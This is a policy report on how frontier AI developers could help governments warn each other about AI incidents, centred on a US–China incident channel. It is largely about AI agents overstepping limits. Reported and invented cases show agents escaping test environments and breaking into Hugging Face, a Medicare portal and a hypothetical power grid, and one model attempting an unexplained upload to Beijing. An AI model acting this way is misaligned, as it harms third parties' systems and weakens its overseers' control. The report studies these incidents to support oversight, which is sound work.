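# The role of frontier AI developers in crisis communication between states

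## Who knows what in an AI emergency, and the routes a warning can take

Crisis communication between states is the exchange of warnings, questions and reassurances by which governments try to stop an accident or a misread signal from growing into a conflict. Its best-known instrument is the hotline, which lets decision-makers reach their counterparts quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recalls that the Soviet embassy in Washington was still handing its messages to a telegraph runner. Often the most useful hotline message is a short one, in which a government says that it caused an incident and did not intend it.

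A government can only send that message if it knows what happened, and in an AI emergency it may not. Private companies, called frontier AI developers or labs, build the most capable general-purpose models and often run them on computers rented from cloud providers. When one of these models does damage abroad, the first people to understand what happened may be engineers with no diplomatic standing.

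Something close to this happened inside one country in July 2026, when models that the American lab OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July (Fortune, 2026). In the days between, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, puts the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation at roughly ten days. A similar delay would be more dangerous between states, because a government that found an unknown intruder in its power grid could do something irreversible in that time.

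### What each party holds

The developer has by far the most detailed record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need after an incident with an agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its own through software tools. The list includes the developer's standing instructions to the system, the user's request, the web pages and files the agent took in, its written reasoning, its actions with their times, the exact model version, the history of recent changes, and access to the model itself to rerun the incident. A developer has most of this for its own agents, along with the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can usually stop the agent by ending the process or revoking its passwords.

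Outsiders get much less information about an incident than the developer does. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would explain why the assistant followed the instructions.

Developers' records can be incomplete, though. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 policy was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reports for agents, adds that even a six-month minimum retention period for logs may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted piece by piece. An agent's written reasoning also does not always match the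 process that produced its actions, so a lab can have every log and still be unsure what caused an incident.

The main thing the developer lacks is information about the damage. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria for international escalation to ten incidents. They found a class of cases in which the developer observes the triggering event but not the harm, which happens outside its systems. The victim sees the harm but not what triggered it. A power company's engineers, for example, can tell which switches were operated, but not who or what operated them.

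The cloud provider has account records (who rents the machine and who pays) and traffic records (which addresses the machine contacted, and when), and it can cut the machine off. It generally does not know what the software was supposed to be doing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) makes the general point that the signs of an incident are scattered across developers, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model, so no single actor can see them all.

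A government has intelligence on who is attacking whom, the legal power to demand records, and diplomats whose word the other side will recognise as official. Only a government can ask its own intelligence services whether they carried out an intrusion. But it depends on others for the technical facts. The London think tank Chatham House (2026) observes that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

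A small episode from October 2026 shows how a model's behavior can remain unexplained when its developer's account is missing. The Canadian company Cohere was running a security test on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba when, by Cohere's account, the model tried to upload a file to a storage address in Beijing. A sandbox, a sealed test environment, blocked the attempt. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) relays TechCrunch's report that early fears of corporate espionage faded quickly, and that researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the behavior was left over from messy training. Cohere would not say whether it was a leftover or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and held that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could tell. Cohere sells competing models to governments, so it has some interest in the question staying open.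 Neither report carried a response from Alibaba.

### Notification, reporting and response

The difference between incident reporting and incident response matters for what a company can do in the first hours of an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, separates the two in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting is a formal, one-way message telling a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred, and it is usually required by law. Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it, and the developer's own teams mostly lead it.

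Incident notification is narrower than either. It is a short, early, factual warning that something has gone wrong. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, Elmgren and Koh use "notification" for a line between Washington and Beijing because "reporting" suggests a regulator and their line would be voluntary. An agreed line of this kind, with named contacts and procedures, is an incident channel. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States had proposed one to China in September 2026.

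The notification should be brief because causes take time to find. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. Its members would benefit from looser deadlines, but the warning is right about the cause of an incident. It applies much less to a message that gives only the place, the time and whether the incident has stopped. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a sensible rule that such messages should include the uncertainty wherever they are passed on, even if that makes the brief harder to digest.

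### Three routes

On the **direct route**, the company warns the foreign government itself. This is the fastest route, because the engineers who stop the agent can also write the message. It is also the most exact, because no officials summarise the message on its way and risk introducing errors. Defenders need exact details such as addresses, account names and times.

A company can describe what its software did, but it cannot commit its government to anything or rule out that government's involvement, since no intelligence agency would tell it. An official in Beijing who takes a call from an American lab therefore has to guess whether the lab is speaking for itself or for Washington. He may mistake an engineer's apology for an official admission, or an honest account for a cover story that Washington wrote. The company also has reasons to understate what happened, because it has to consider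 lawsuits, customers and investors. And if it explains how the agent got in, the recipient also learns how to break in somewhere else.

On the **home route**, the company tells its home government (that of the country where it is headquartered), which decides whether to warn anyone abroad. The argument for this route is that the government has the authority to make that decision. The essay on the first 72 hours says technical experts should assess what happened and whether it can spread, while officials decide, among other things, whether to contact foreign counterparts. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out the domestic half of such a system. Providers would notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment if needed. The scheme covers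 systems already released to the public, so it would leave out models still in testing, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Parts of the home route now exist in the United States. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House had told AI companies in October 2026 to report security incidents. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described the new White House task force repeating the demand. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the initial report did not specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. California has a statute, but its thresholds are high. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers loss of control of a model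 only where it causes death or bodily injury. That clause probably would not cover an agent that strayed into a foreign network without injuring anyone.

Gomez and colleagues instead propose that loss of developer control should trigger international escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of certain diseases regardless of the number of cases. This seems the better trigger for a warning between states, because the most important harm may be the other side's reaction, which would come before anyone had counted the injured.

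A warning sent by the home route may arrive late or not at all. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither Washington nor Beijing yet has an institutional set-up that combines the skill to evaluate models with national-security authority, so a warning has to cross between offices that do not usually work together. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the Hainan air collision in 2001, and that the defence telephone link between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. A home government may also prefer to say nothing, because an accident that exposes a rival's weak spot is useful intelligence and admitting an accident at home is embarrassing.

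On the **third-party route**, the warning passes through an international body or another state's technical institute. A competent outsider could check the lab's account against its logs and report the same findings to both governments, so neither would have to take the other's word. It could also keep the lab's trade secrets out of the message. Chatham House recommends expert-to-expert networks like those that already exist in cybersecurity, and recipients would be more inclined to trust a warning from someone they have dealt with for years. But each extra step adds hours and lets more people know about a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed. It is also hard to find a third party that both sides consider neutral. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the skills, but officials in Beijing would probably see it as an American ally. Even an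 outsider who can vouch for the logs may be unable to vouch for the intentions of the United States.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A lab in San Francisco is testing an agent on computers that it rents in a data centre in Ireland. The agent's task is to find weaknesses in a mock-up of an electricity company's network. Someone has left the machines connected to the internet by mistake, and the agent finds a real Chinese power company that uses the same software and logs in with a factory password. It is 9 a.m. on a summer Saturday in Beijing, 2 a.m. in Ireland, and 9 p.m. on Friday in Washington. An alarm reaches an engineer at the lab, who shuts the agent down after forty minutes. (That is generous. The models in the July case were reportedly active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.)

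The lab's choice of warning route affects who knows what only after the first hour. At the end of that hour, the lab has a full list of the agent's actions and a foreign address it has not yet identified. The cloud provider has the account name and the traffic record, which nobody has opened. The power company has an alarm, a record of a login to a control system, and a source address that belongs to an American cloud provider in Ireland.

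| Time since entry | Direct route | Home route | Third-party route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The lab is looking for someone to call in China. No government knows. | The lab has called CAISI, the US government's main technical contact with AI developers. US officials know that an agent got out, and not where it went. | The lab is sending its first logs to a foreign institute. Neither Washington nor Beijing knows. |
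| 6 hours | The power company and Chinese officials have the agent's addresses and the time it stopped, in the lab's words. Washington may first hear of it from Beijing. | CAISI knows who the victim is. It is 3 a.m. in Washington, and officials are asking the intelligence agencies whether any American operation touches the same network. Beijing has only the victim's alarm. | The institute has checked that the logs fit an escaped test. Beijing has the victim's alarm and perhaps a notice that a finding will follow. |
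| 24 hours | Beijing has a detailed technical account and possibly still no word from the US government. | Beijing has an official American statement with the lab's data attached, if someone picked up the phone. | Both capitals have the same technical finding. Beijing has no assurance from Washington unless Washington has sent one separately. |

Chinese officials who had only the victim's alarm to go on could reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that a US agency was preparing to switch off the power in some future war. They would know that somebody had entered an electricity network from American-owned computers, on a weekend, working faster than a human could. They could take the Irish address for a disguise or a sign of Irish consent, and might protest to Dublin, where nobody had heard of the intrusion. The lab's quick reaction would look worst of all, because a defender could take an intruder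 who disappears after forty minutes for a professional who has finished installing something. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, already describe relations between the major powers as marked by "deep mistrust", and in that setting officials would not recognise an engineer's good deed.

Under the home route, Beijing can hold this reading for most of a day while Washington establishes what happened, which it must do for its denial to be credible. Under the direct route, Beijing hears an explanation by the afternoon, but from a company, and Washington's silence may look like a government using a contractor to avoid answering for itself. Under the third-party route, Beijing faces the same long wait as under the home route, at least until the institute's notice arrives, and then has to judge whose side the institute is on.

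Whichever route the warning takes, the lab can support it by including in its first message the exact minute it cut the agent off and every address the agent used, which the power company can compare with its own records. A match shows that the sender controlled the intruder, but it doesn't rule out that someone in the US government gave the order, since a state operator could supply the same details and a state that had given the order would also deny it. To offer stronger evidence, the lab would have to hand over the agent's instructions and written reasoning, which are among the things it least wants a foreign government to read, and which a suspicious reader could still call forged.

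## The US–China AI incident channel and the place of companies behind it

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a line that could carry a warning like the one in the invented case. They have said very little about how it will work. Each government announced it in a sentence mentioning only the two countries, although nearly every warning would have to start with a company.

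### How the two governments got there

Official US–China talks on AI had already failed once. According to Singer (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to a May 2024 meeting in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society instead describes the American delegation, led by a White House official and a State Department envoy, as generalists. It says the arrangement ended with the Biden administration mainly because no institution with technical skill and authority over frontier models supported it.

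Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc, the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, and the Chinese state news agency's account of the day listed AI among the subjects but did not address the proposal.

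On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi had finished their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet saying that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council, its cabinet, published its own text the next day. The two passages, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the Chinese text has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to the new name, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

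The mismatch could matter during an incident. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far more capable than people, so an official who did not want to send or accept a warning could say that a test agent with a factory password did not qualify.

The agreement to set up the line did not settle what the two sides would send over it. Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reports that on 3 October, a week after both texts appeared, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process to Beijing and thought the Chinese would accept one. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel. He gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

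Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen the following week, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Speaking on CNBC after their meeting, Bessent reported an understanding that people must take part in important military decisions involving AI, according to a summary of the interview in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. The summary gives no opening date for the incident line, so it seems safest to treat the channel as agreed but not yet working.

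### Each side warns about its own models

Bessent's November speech contains the clearest description of the line's purpose. He says it will let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents connected with its superintelligence models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian translation by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. EconoTimes, in English, describes a channel for "serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the aim is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

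The September proposal was based on how serious an incident was. The November wording also makes the government of the country where the model was built responsible for giving the warning, wherever the damage happens. In the invented case, that would be Washington. This rule is reasonable because the developer's side is better placed to find out what triggered the incident.

The rule also commits both countries to the home route, and a government cannot warn anyone about an accident that its own companies have not reported to it. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

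The rule suits models that run on machines their developer controls, but it works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. Almost all of China's models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Beijing would be responsible for sending the warning, though probably nobody in China would know about the attack. Bessent worries most about this kind of model. He told Axios that the Chinese models came "without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world".

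He also told Axios, according to Brown's report, that a Chinese model called Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American lab Anthropic. Because both the model and the data were Chinese, Beijing would give notice under the November rule. But the company that received the data, and might have noticed first, was American. The rule does not clearly provide for a company that learns of an incident involving the other side's model.

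### An American lab's warning

The San Francisco lab in the invented case first calls its own government. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. Federal bills such as the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act have stalled in Congress. Some states have passed reporting laws, but these do not create a duty to report to the federal government.

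The White House told companies in October to report security incidents, and its new Super Intelligence Force is working out how they should do so. Lee and Hedlin observe that the force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a voluntary agreement that he called "morally binding". NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to Lee and Hedlin, the accord commits signatories to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no duty or deadline for notifying regulators. A signatory could therefore find an escaped agent, fix the fault and record the incident for its auditor without telling any official, and still comply with the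 accord.

Five developers have agreements that allow CAISI to evaluate their advanced models. Asia Society names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta signed the accord but is not on this list. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release. An executive order of June 2026 added a second voluntary arrangement, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release for classified testing of its cyber abilities. Both arrangements cover model testing, not accidents. Their main value in an emergency is that a lab engineer will already know someone at CAISI to call.

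Even that contact may be shaky. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The centre also has very little money for the work it may have to do. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart.

A lab is not free to ignore Washington, because the government has strong means of pressure unrelated to incident reporting. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to two models, and the company took one of them off the market, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. Bessent says the administration reserves the right to intervene if a lab presses ahead despite safety concerns. A lab caught hiding an escape could expect worse than a fine. But the same pressure gives the lab a reason to hesitate, since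 a prompt report might bring an order to withdraw the model. Because there is no federal duty to report, and so no federal deadline, the lab can spend a day with its lawyers before anyone in Washington knows about the incident.

Once the lab has called, someone in government has to decide whether to tell Beijing, but it is not clear who. Asia Society lists nine offices with some claim on frontier AI, among them the Treasury, the State Department, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), and finds that none is clearly in charge of it. Bessent leads on China, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little history with AI. The NSA has far more influence, but its job is both to defend American networks and to get into foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep an agent's accidental route into a Chinese power company secret.

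Officials would also need to agree on which incidents justify using the line, which Berkowitz found unclear after the summit. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The hypothetical intrusion lasted forty minutes and caused no power cuts. It would warrant a warning to Beijing under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's, although a Chinese official who saw an unexplained login to a control system would badly want one.

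The American threshold may also be hard to explain to China. Under the June order, the security agencies set a classified benchmark for deciding which models are dangerous enough in cyber operations to need special handling. It is classified because the thresholds could reveal the United States' own capabilities. If officials used it to decide which incidents were serious, they could not tell Beijing why one incident led to a call and another did not.

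The next step is the call to Beijing. As Bessent describes it, the line will allow, but again not require, each country to notify the other, and nobody has announced a time limit. Beijing also might not answer. Elmgren and Koh point out that China left the defence telephone link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again during the balloon incident of 2023. They want civilian agencies to run the AI line because political shocks disrupt military contacts most easily.

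Communication from Beijing back to the lab is the slowest part. Beijing will have questions that only the lab can answer, such as whether the agent copied anything or left any software behind. A question would pass from the Chinese ministry to the State Department (if that is where the American end sits), then to CAISI and then to the lab, and the answer would return the same way. At two hours for each handover, one question and its answer take twelve hours. The lab has no more of a duty to answer than it had to call, and its lawyers will want to read the reply. Beijing's own information has to reach the lab by the same route. The power company might have a record of a second login that the lab missed, and the lab would need to know about it quickly to look for another agent still running.

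### A Chinese lab's warning

If the escaped agent belonged to a lab in Hangzhou and the power company were in Ohio, the obstacles would be different. The Chinese government has much broader authority over its technology companies than the US government does, and Lee and Hedlin do not think it faces the political obstacles that have held up rules in Washington. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, has recently required safety testing, controls on model behaviour, traceability, and protection against system flaws and loss of control. Chinese rules already make companies report software flaws to the state. Elmgren and Koh note that in 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. A Chinese lab that told no one about the escape would therefore be taking a bigger risk than an American lab.

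The CAC can demand a lab's report and might have it within hours, but its officials might have nobody nearby who could understand it or tell whether it was true. Oversight is split between the CAC, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the science ministry and others, and Lee and Hedlin find no specialised central body comparable to CAISI. Many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes, which cannot compel a company to give them access to its best models or internal records. Elmgren and Koh describe domestic incident reporting as underdeveloped in both China and the United States, and Triolo thinks both countries still need a domestic system that requires companies to report.

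It is also uncertain whether a Chinese lab would report the same kind of event. According to Brown, China's spy chief warned in September that AI could be used for "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten political stability. Given that worry, news of a chatbot spreading forbidden political material might reach senior officials faster than news of an agent straying into an American network. This is a guess, but it is a reason to agree on examples of "serious incidents" and not only on the term itself.

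Beijing's reply to Washington would probably come from the foreign ministry, which has the diplomats but lacks the technical knowledge. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose officials could pass a warning to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. The CAC is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party, and they advise that it take part as the state body, because an American official would read a message from the Party differently.

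Washington might misjudge a Chinese warning. On CNBC after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said that any AI-based attack seen today originates in them. He was wrong, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. But an official who believed him would take a Chinese notice of an accident as an admission of guilt, and would be slow to believe a Chinese complaint about an American agent.

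A Chinese lab may have nothing to report about an open-weight model because it has no records. Lee and Hedlin stress that developers can see much less once they have published a model's weights. They recommend a framework by the Chinese lab Z.ai and the AI-safety organisation Concordia as a possible template. It sorts models into a green zone for full publication, a yellow zone for release in stages or only through the developer's own interface while evaluation continues, and a red zone for models held back pending review. Lee and Hedlin are concerned with safety before release, but the yellow zone would also help the incident line, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can see what the model did and can switch it off.

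### Where the proposals put the companies

The most detailed published plan for the channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, because it has experience running the American end of a nuclear notification line, and that CAISI provide technical support. Companies would work through CAISI and never speak on the channel themselves. The channel would be voluntary and carry only factual, technical information about an incident. It would exclude attribution, intelligence exchange and arguments about AI policy, and clear attacks by one state on another would be handled through other channels. Officials would use it regularly between emergencies to keep it in working order.

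Keeping attribution off the channel makes sense for accusations, which would soon turn it into another place to quarrel. The rule is harder to apply to admissions. In the hypothetical case, the most useful message Washington could send is that the agent belonged to an American lab and nobody meant it to be there, which is itself an attribution. The rule would work if it barred each side from blaming the other but let each admit its own responsibility.

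The plan's definition is also too narrow for the case that seems most dangerous. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. If an AI agent enters a power company's network and stops after forty minutes, no such response is needed, but an explanation is urgently needed. The definition leaves out that need, even though their list of suitable topics includes loss of control and unintended cross-border effects.

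IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller version, in which the two governments would notify each other of incidents over the line, agree on shared definitions, exchange routine information, and consult each other after an incident to review what happened. A coordinating group with several subgroups would run this, using a format adapted from the forum where the two countries' militaries discuss dangerous encounters at sea. Developers could contribute most easily to the review, when there is time to check their account and remove what they do not want to share.

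Carnegie's researchers give the companies a role in preparing officials. Singer advises the US government to work closely with frontier developers, who know their products better than anyone, while staying alert to their interests. He was writing about talks on how to test models, where officials have weeks to consult a lab. His colleague Sheehan argues for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). As MacCarthy and Schonander explain it, each side would adopt safety measures without making them depend on concessions from the other. Applied to the incident line, this means that Washington need not wait for Beijing before requiring American labs to report incidents. It needs those reports anyway to deal with incidents at home.

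MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, proposed regular meetings where senior officials and technical experts from government agencies would exchange technical practice, perhaps with a promise to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happened. They did not mention including companies. They thought Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase. Two months later the two governments announced a channel for incidents without any published red lines, which fell between the two proposals. Triolo wanted "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise" involved. The phrase leaves open whether these experts should still be working for the labs.

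Only one of these proposals gives companies a formal role. *Incident reporting*, a short policy paper, proposes that a working group of developers from both countries review incident reports. Each government would send a brief summary within 48 hours through existing secure contact points. The summary would describe the model, the failure and its effects, whether the developer had contained it, and the follow-up. The scheme would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, so that companies would have less to fear from reporting honestly. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September talks that the American side planned to ask labs in both countries to share information about threats.

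In a joint review by developers, engineers from OpenAI or DeepSeek would quickly notice an account that made no technical sense. But the review would also show each company the details of its competitors' worst incidents, and few would volunteer for that. The 48-hour limit is also a problem, because the Chinese officials in the hypothetical case could have drawn their conclusion and acted on it within that time.

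In a more modest arrangement, officials would send the first notice and then bring the lab's engineers into the call to answer questions, with a diplomat chairing. This would shorten the twelve-hour loop without anyone having to rely on a company's account of what Washington intended. It would still need a rule requiring the engineers to join the call.

### Commercial interests and secrets

Labs given a part in the channel would be competitors of the companies on the other side, and might exaggerate a Chinese rival's accident or play down their own. Beijing would have grounds for suspicion even if a lab behaved well. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, its scheme to help organisations defend against attacks made possible by its Mythos model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. MacCarthy and Schonander,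 who report both facts, think that offering Chinese institutions access now is not even worth discussing in the talks. There may be good reasons for refusing, but a company that has denied a Chinese institution its best defensive tool is not a neutral messenger to Beijing.

Using CAISI as an intermediary does not entirely remove this problem. Asia Society calls it indispensable for technical discussion but politically awkward as a diplomatic counterpart, partly because it also produces American assessments of Chinese companies' models. Chinese officials would be hearing about an American accident from a body that also evaluates their companies.

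Singer replies that governments should use the companies' knowledge while staying aware of their interests. This is sensible, but awareness is not enough in an emergency, because for several hours officials may have no other source to compare with the lab's account. They would do better to ask the lab first for details that the victim can check, and to treat its explanation of the cause as provisional. Lee and Hedlin would add outside auditors with a clear mandate and a duty to report, chosen and paid by an industry body or a government agency. Officials could then consult someone who had seen the lab's records before the emergency, although an auditor could confirm very little in the first hour.

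To encourage honest reporting, the policy paper on incident reporting proposes confidentiality and no penalties, while Lee and Hedlin want binding rules. A lab that fears an order to withdraw its model will say more if it knows that a report cannot be used against it. But a purely voluntary scheme depends on labs being most willing to report when they are most embarrassed. A legal duty to report the bare fact of an accident quickly, with protection for what the lab says in that first message, would combine the two approaches. The protection should not cover the conduct that caused the accident, or a careless lab could escape liability just by reporting it.

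The other main objection is that secrets could leak. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) responds by distinguishing between topics. During the Cold War the United States thought it was safer if the Soviet Union had good locks on its nuclear weapons, and it may likewise want Chinese AI to be safe. But cooperation on technical safety methods could also help China build better models, so RAND considers risk-management procedures and incident reporting safer topics. For talks about testing, Singer says that neither side should explain how it tries to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge from fields such as biology that could make a dangerous model more dangerous.

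This answer works well for a first notice, because the time, the place, the addresses and the fact that the agent has stopped would reveal almost nothing about how the lab trains its models. It is weaker for later questions, which may call for the agent's instructions and written reasoning. Triolo thinks the line could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. After a single leak to a competitor, every lab's lawyers might advise against sharing anything.

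Some American officials may also fear that China will demand concessions for taking part, and Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that it has won them in earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal danger, since neither would then gain by threatening to withdraw from the line. The choice to leave chip controls out of the September talks should help. A line that takes few resources and commits neither side to much should also help, though the weak commitment means nobody can count on its use.

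### Unofficial talks

Some labs have met Chinese experts without waiting for governments. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks, which covered the risks of AI and research on making it safe. Participants said that American, British and Chinese officials knew about them.

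Contacts of this kind can give two groups of engineers a common vocabulary, and published work shows some sign of one too. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer recounts that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. A warning that uses a phrase such as "loss of control" is easier to understand if the reader has used the same tests. But familiarity has limits, as the Chinese think tank found when it asked for Mythos.

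Unofficial contacts of this kind would not be enough to deliver a warning. A professor at Tsinghua is not on duty at nine on a Saturday morning, has no authority to speak for the ministry, and cannot check a stranger's claim that an agent has stopped. If he passed the message up, officials might ask why an American company had chosen him, which would put him in an uncomfortable position. He might still be able to give the lab the name of the right person at the CAC and confirm to that person that the engineer on the phone works for the lab.

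## OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI warned Australia directly in September 2026, when it emailed a government agency to report that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a website for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The circumstances suited a direct warning, since Australia and the United States are allies and the agent does not appear to have reached any patient's records. Yet the prime minister's office first heard of the break-in nine days after the email and 13 weeks after the break-in.

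Outsiders can follow this warning almost step by step because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, arranges them as a timeline.

### From the break-in to the announcement

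The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and it was doing ordinary research. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, for which published statistics should have been enough. According to Information Age, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Canberra time, it got past the portal's restrictions, read some internal files and wrote a small test file on the server. It was late morning on Thursday 18 June in San Francisco, which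 is probably why the prime minister and most of the press date the incident to 18 June.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the incident. OpenAI found it only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, when it began reviewing its records of billions of earlier runs. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August.

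Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

OpenAI reported the flaw in a five-paragraph email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. It sent the email at 9.42 a.m. on a Wednesday in San Francisco, which was 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September in Canberra. Services Australia's cybersecurity team did not find it until 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily sweep of the inbox. On Monday the team began checking whether the flaw was real, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September,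 with help from staff who test systems by trying to break into them.

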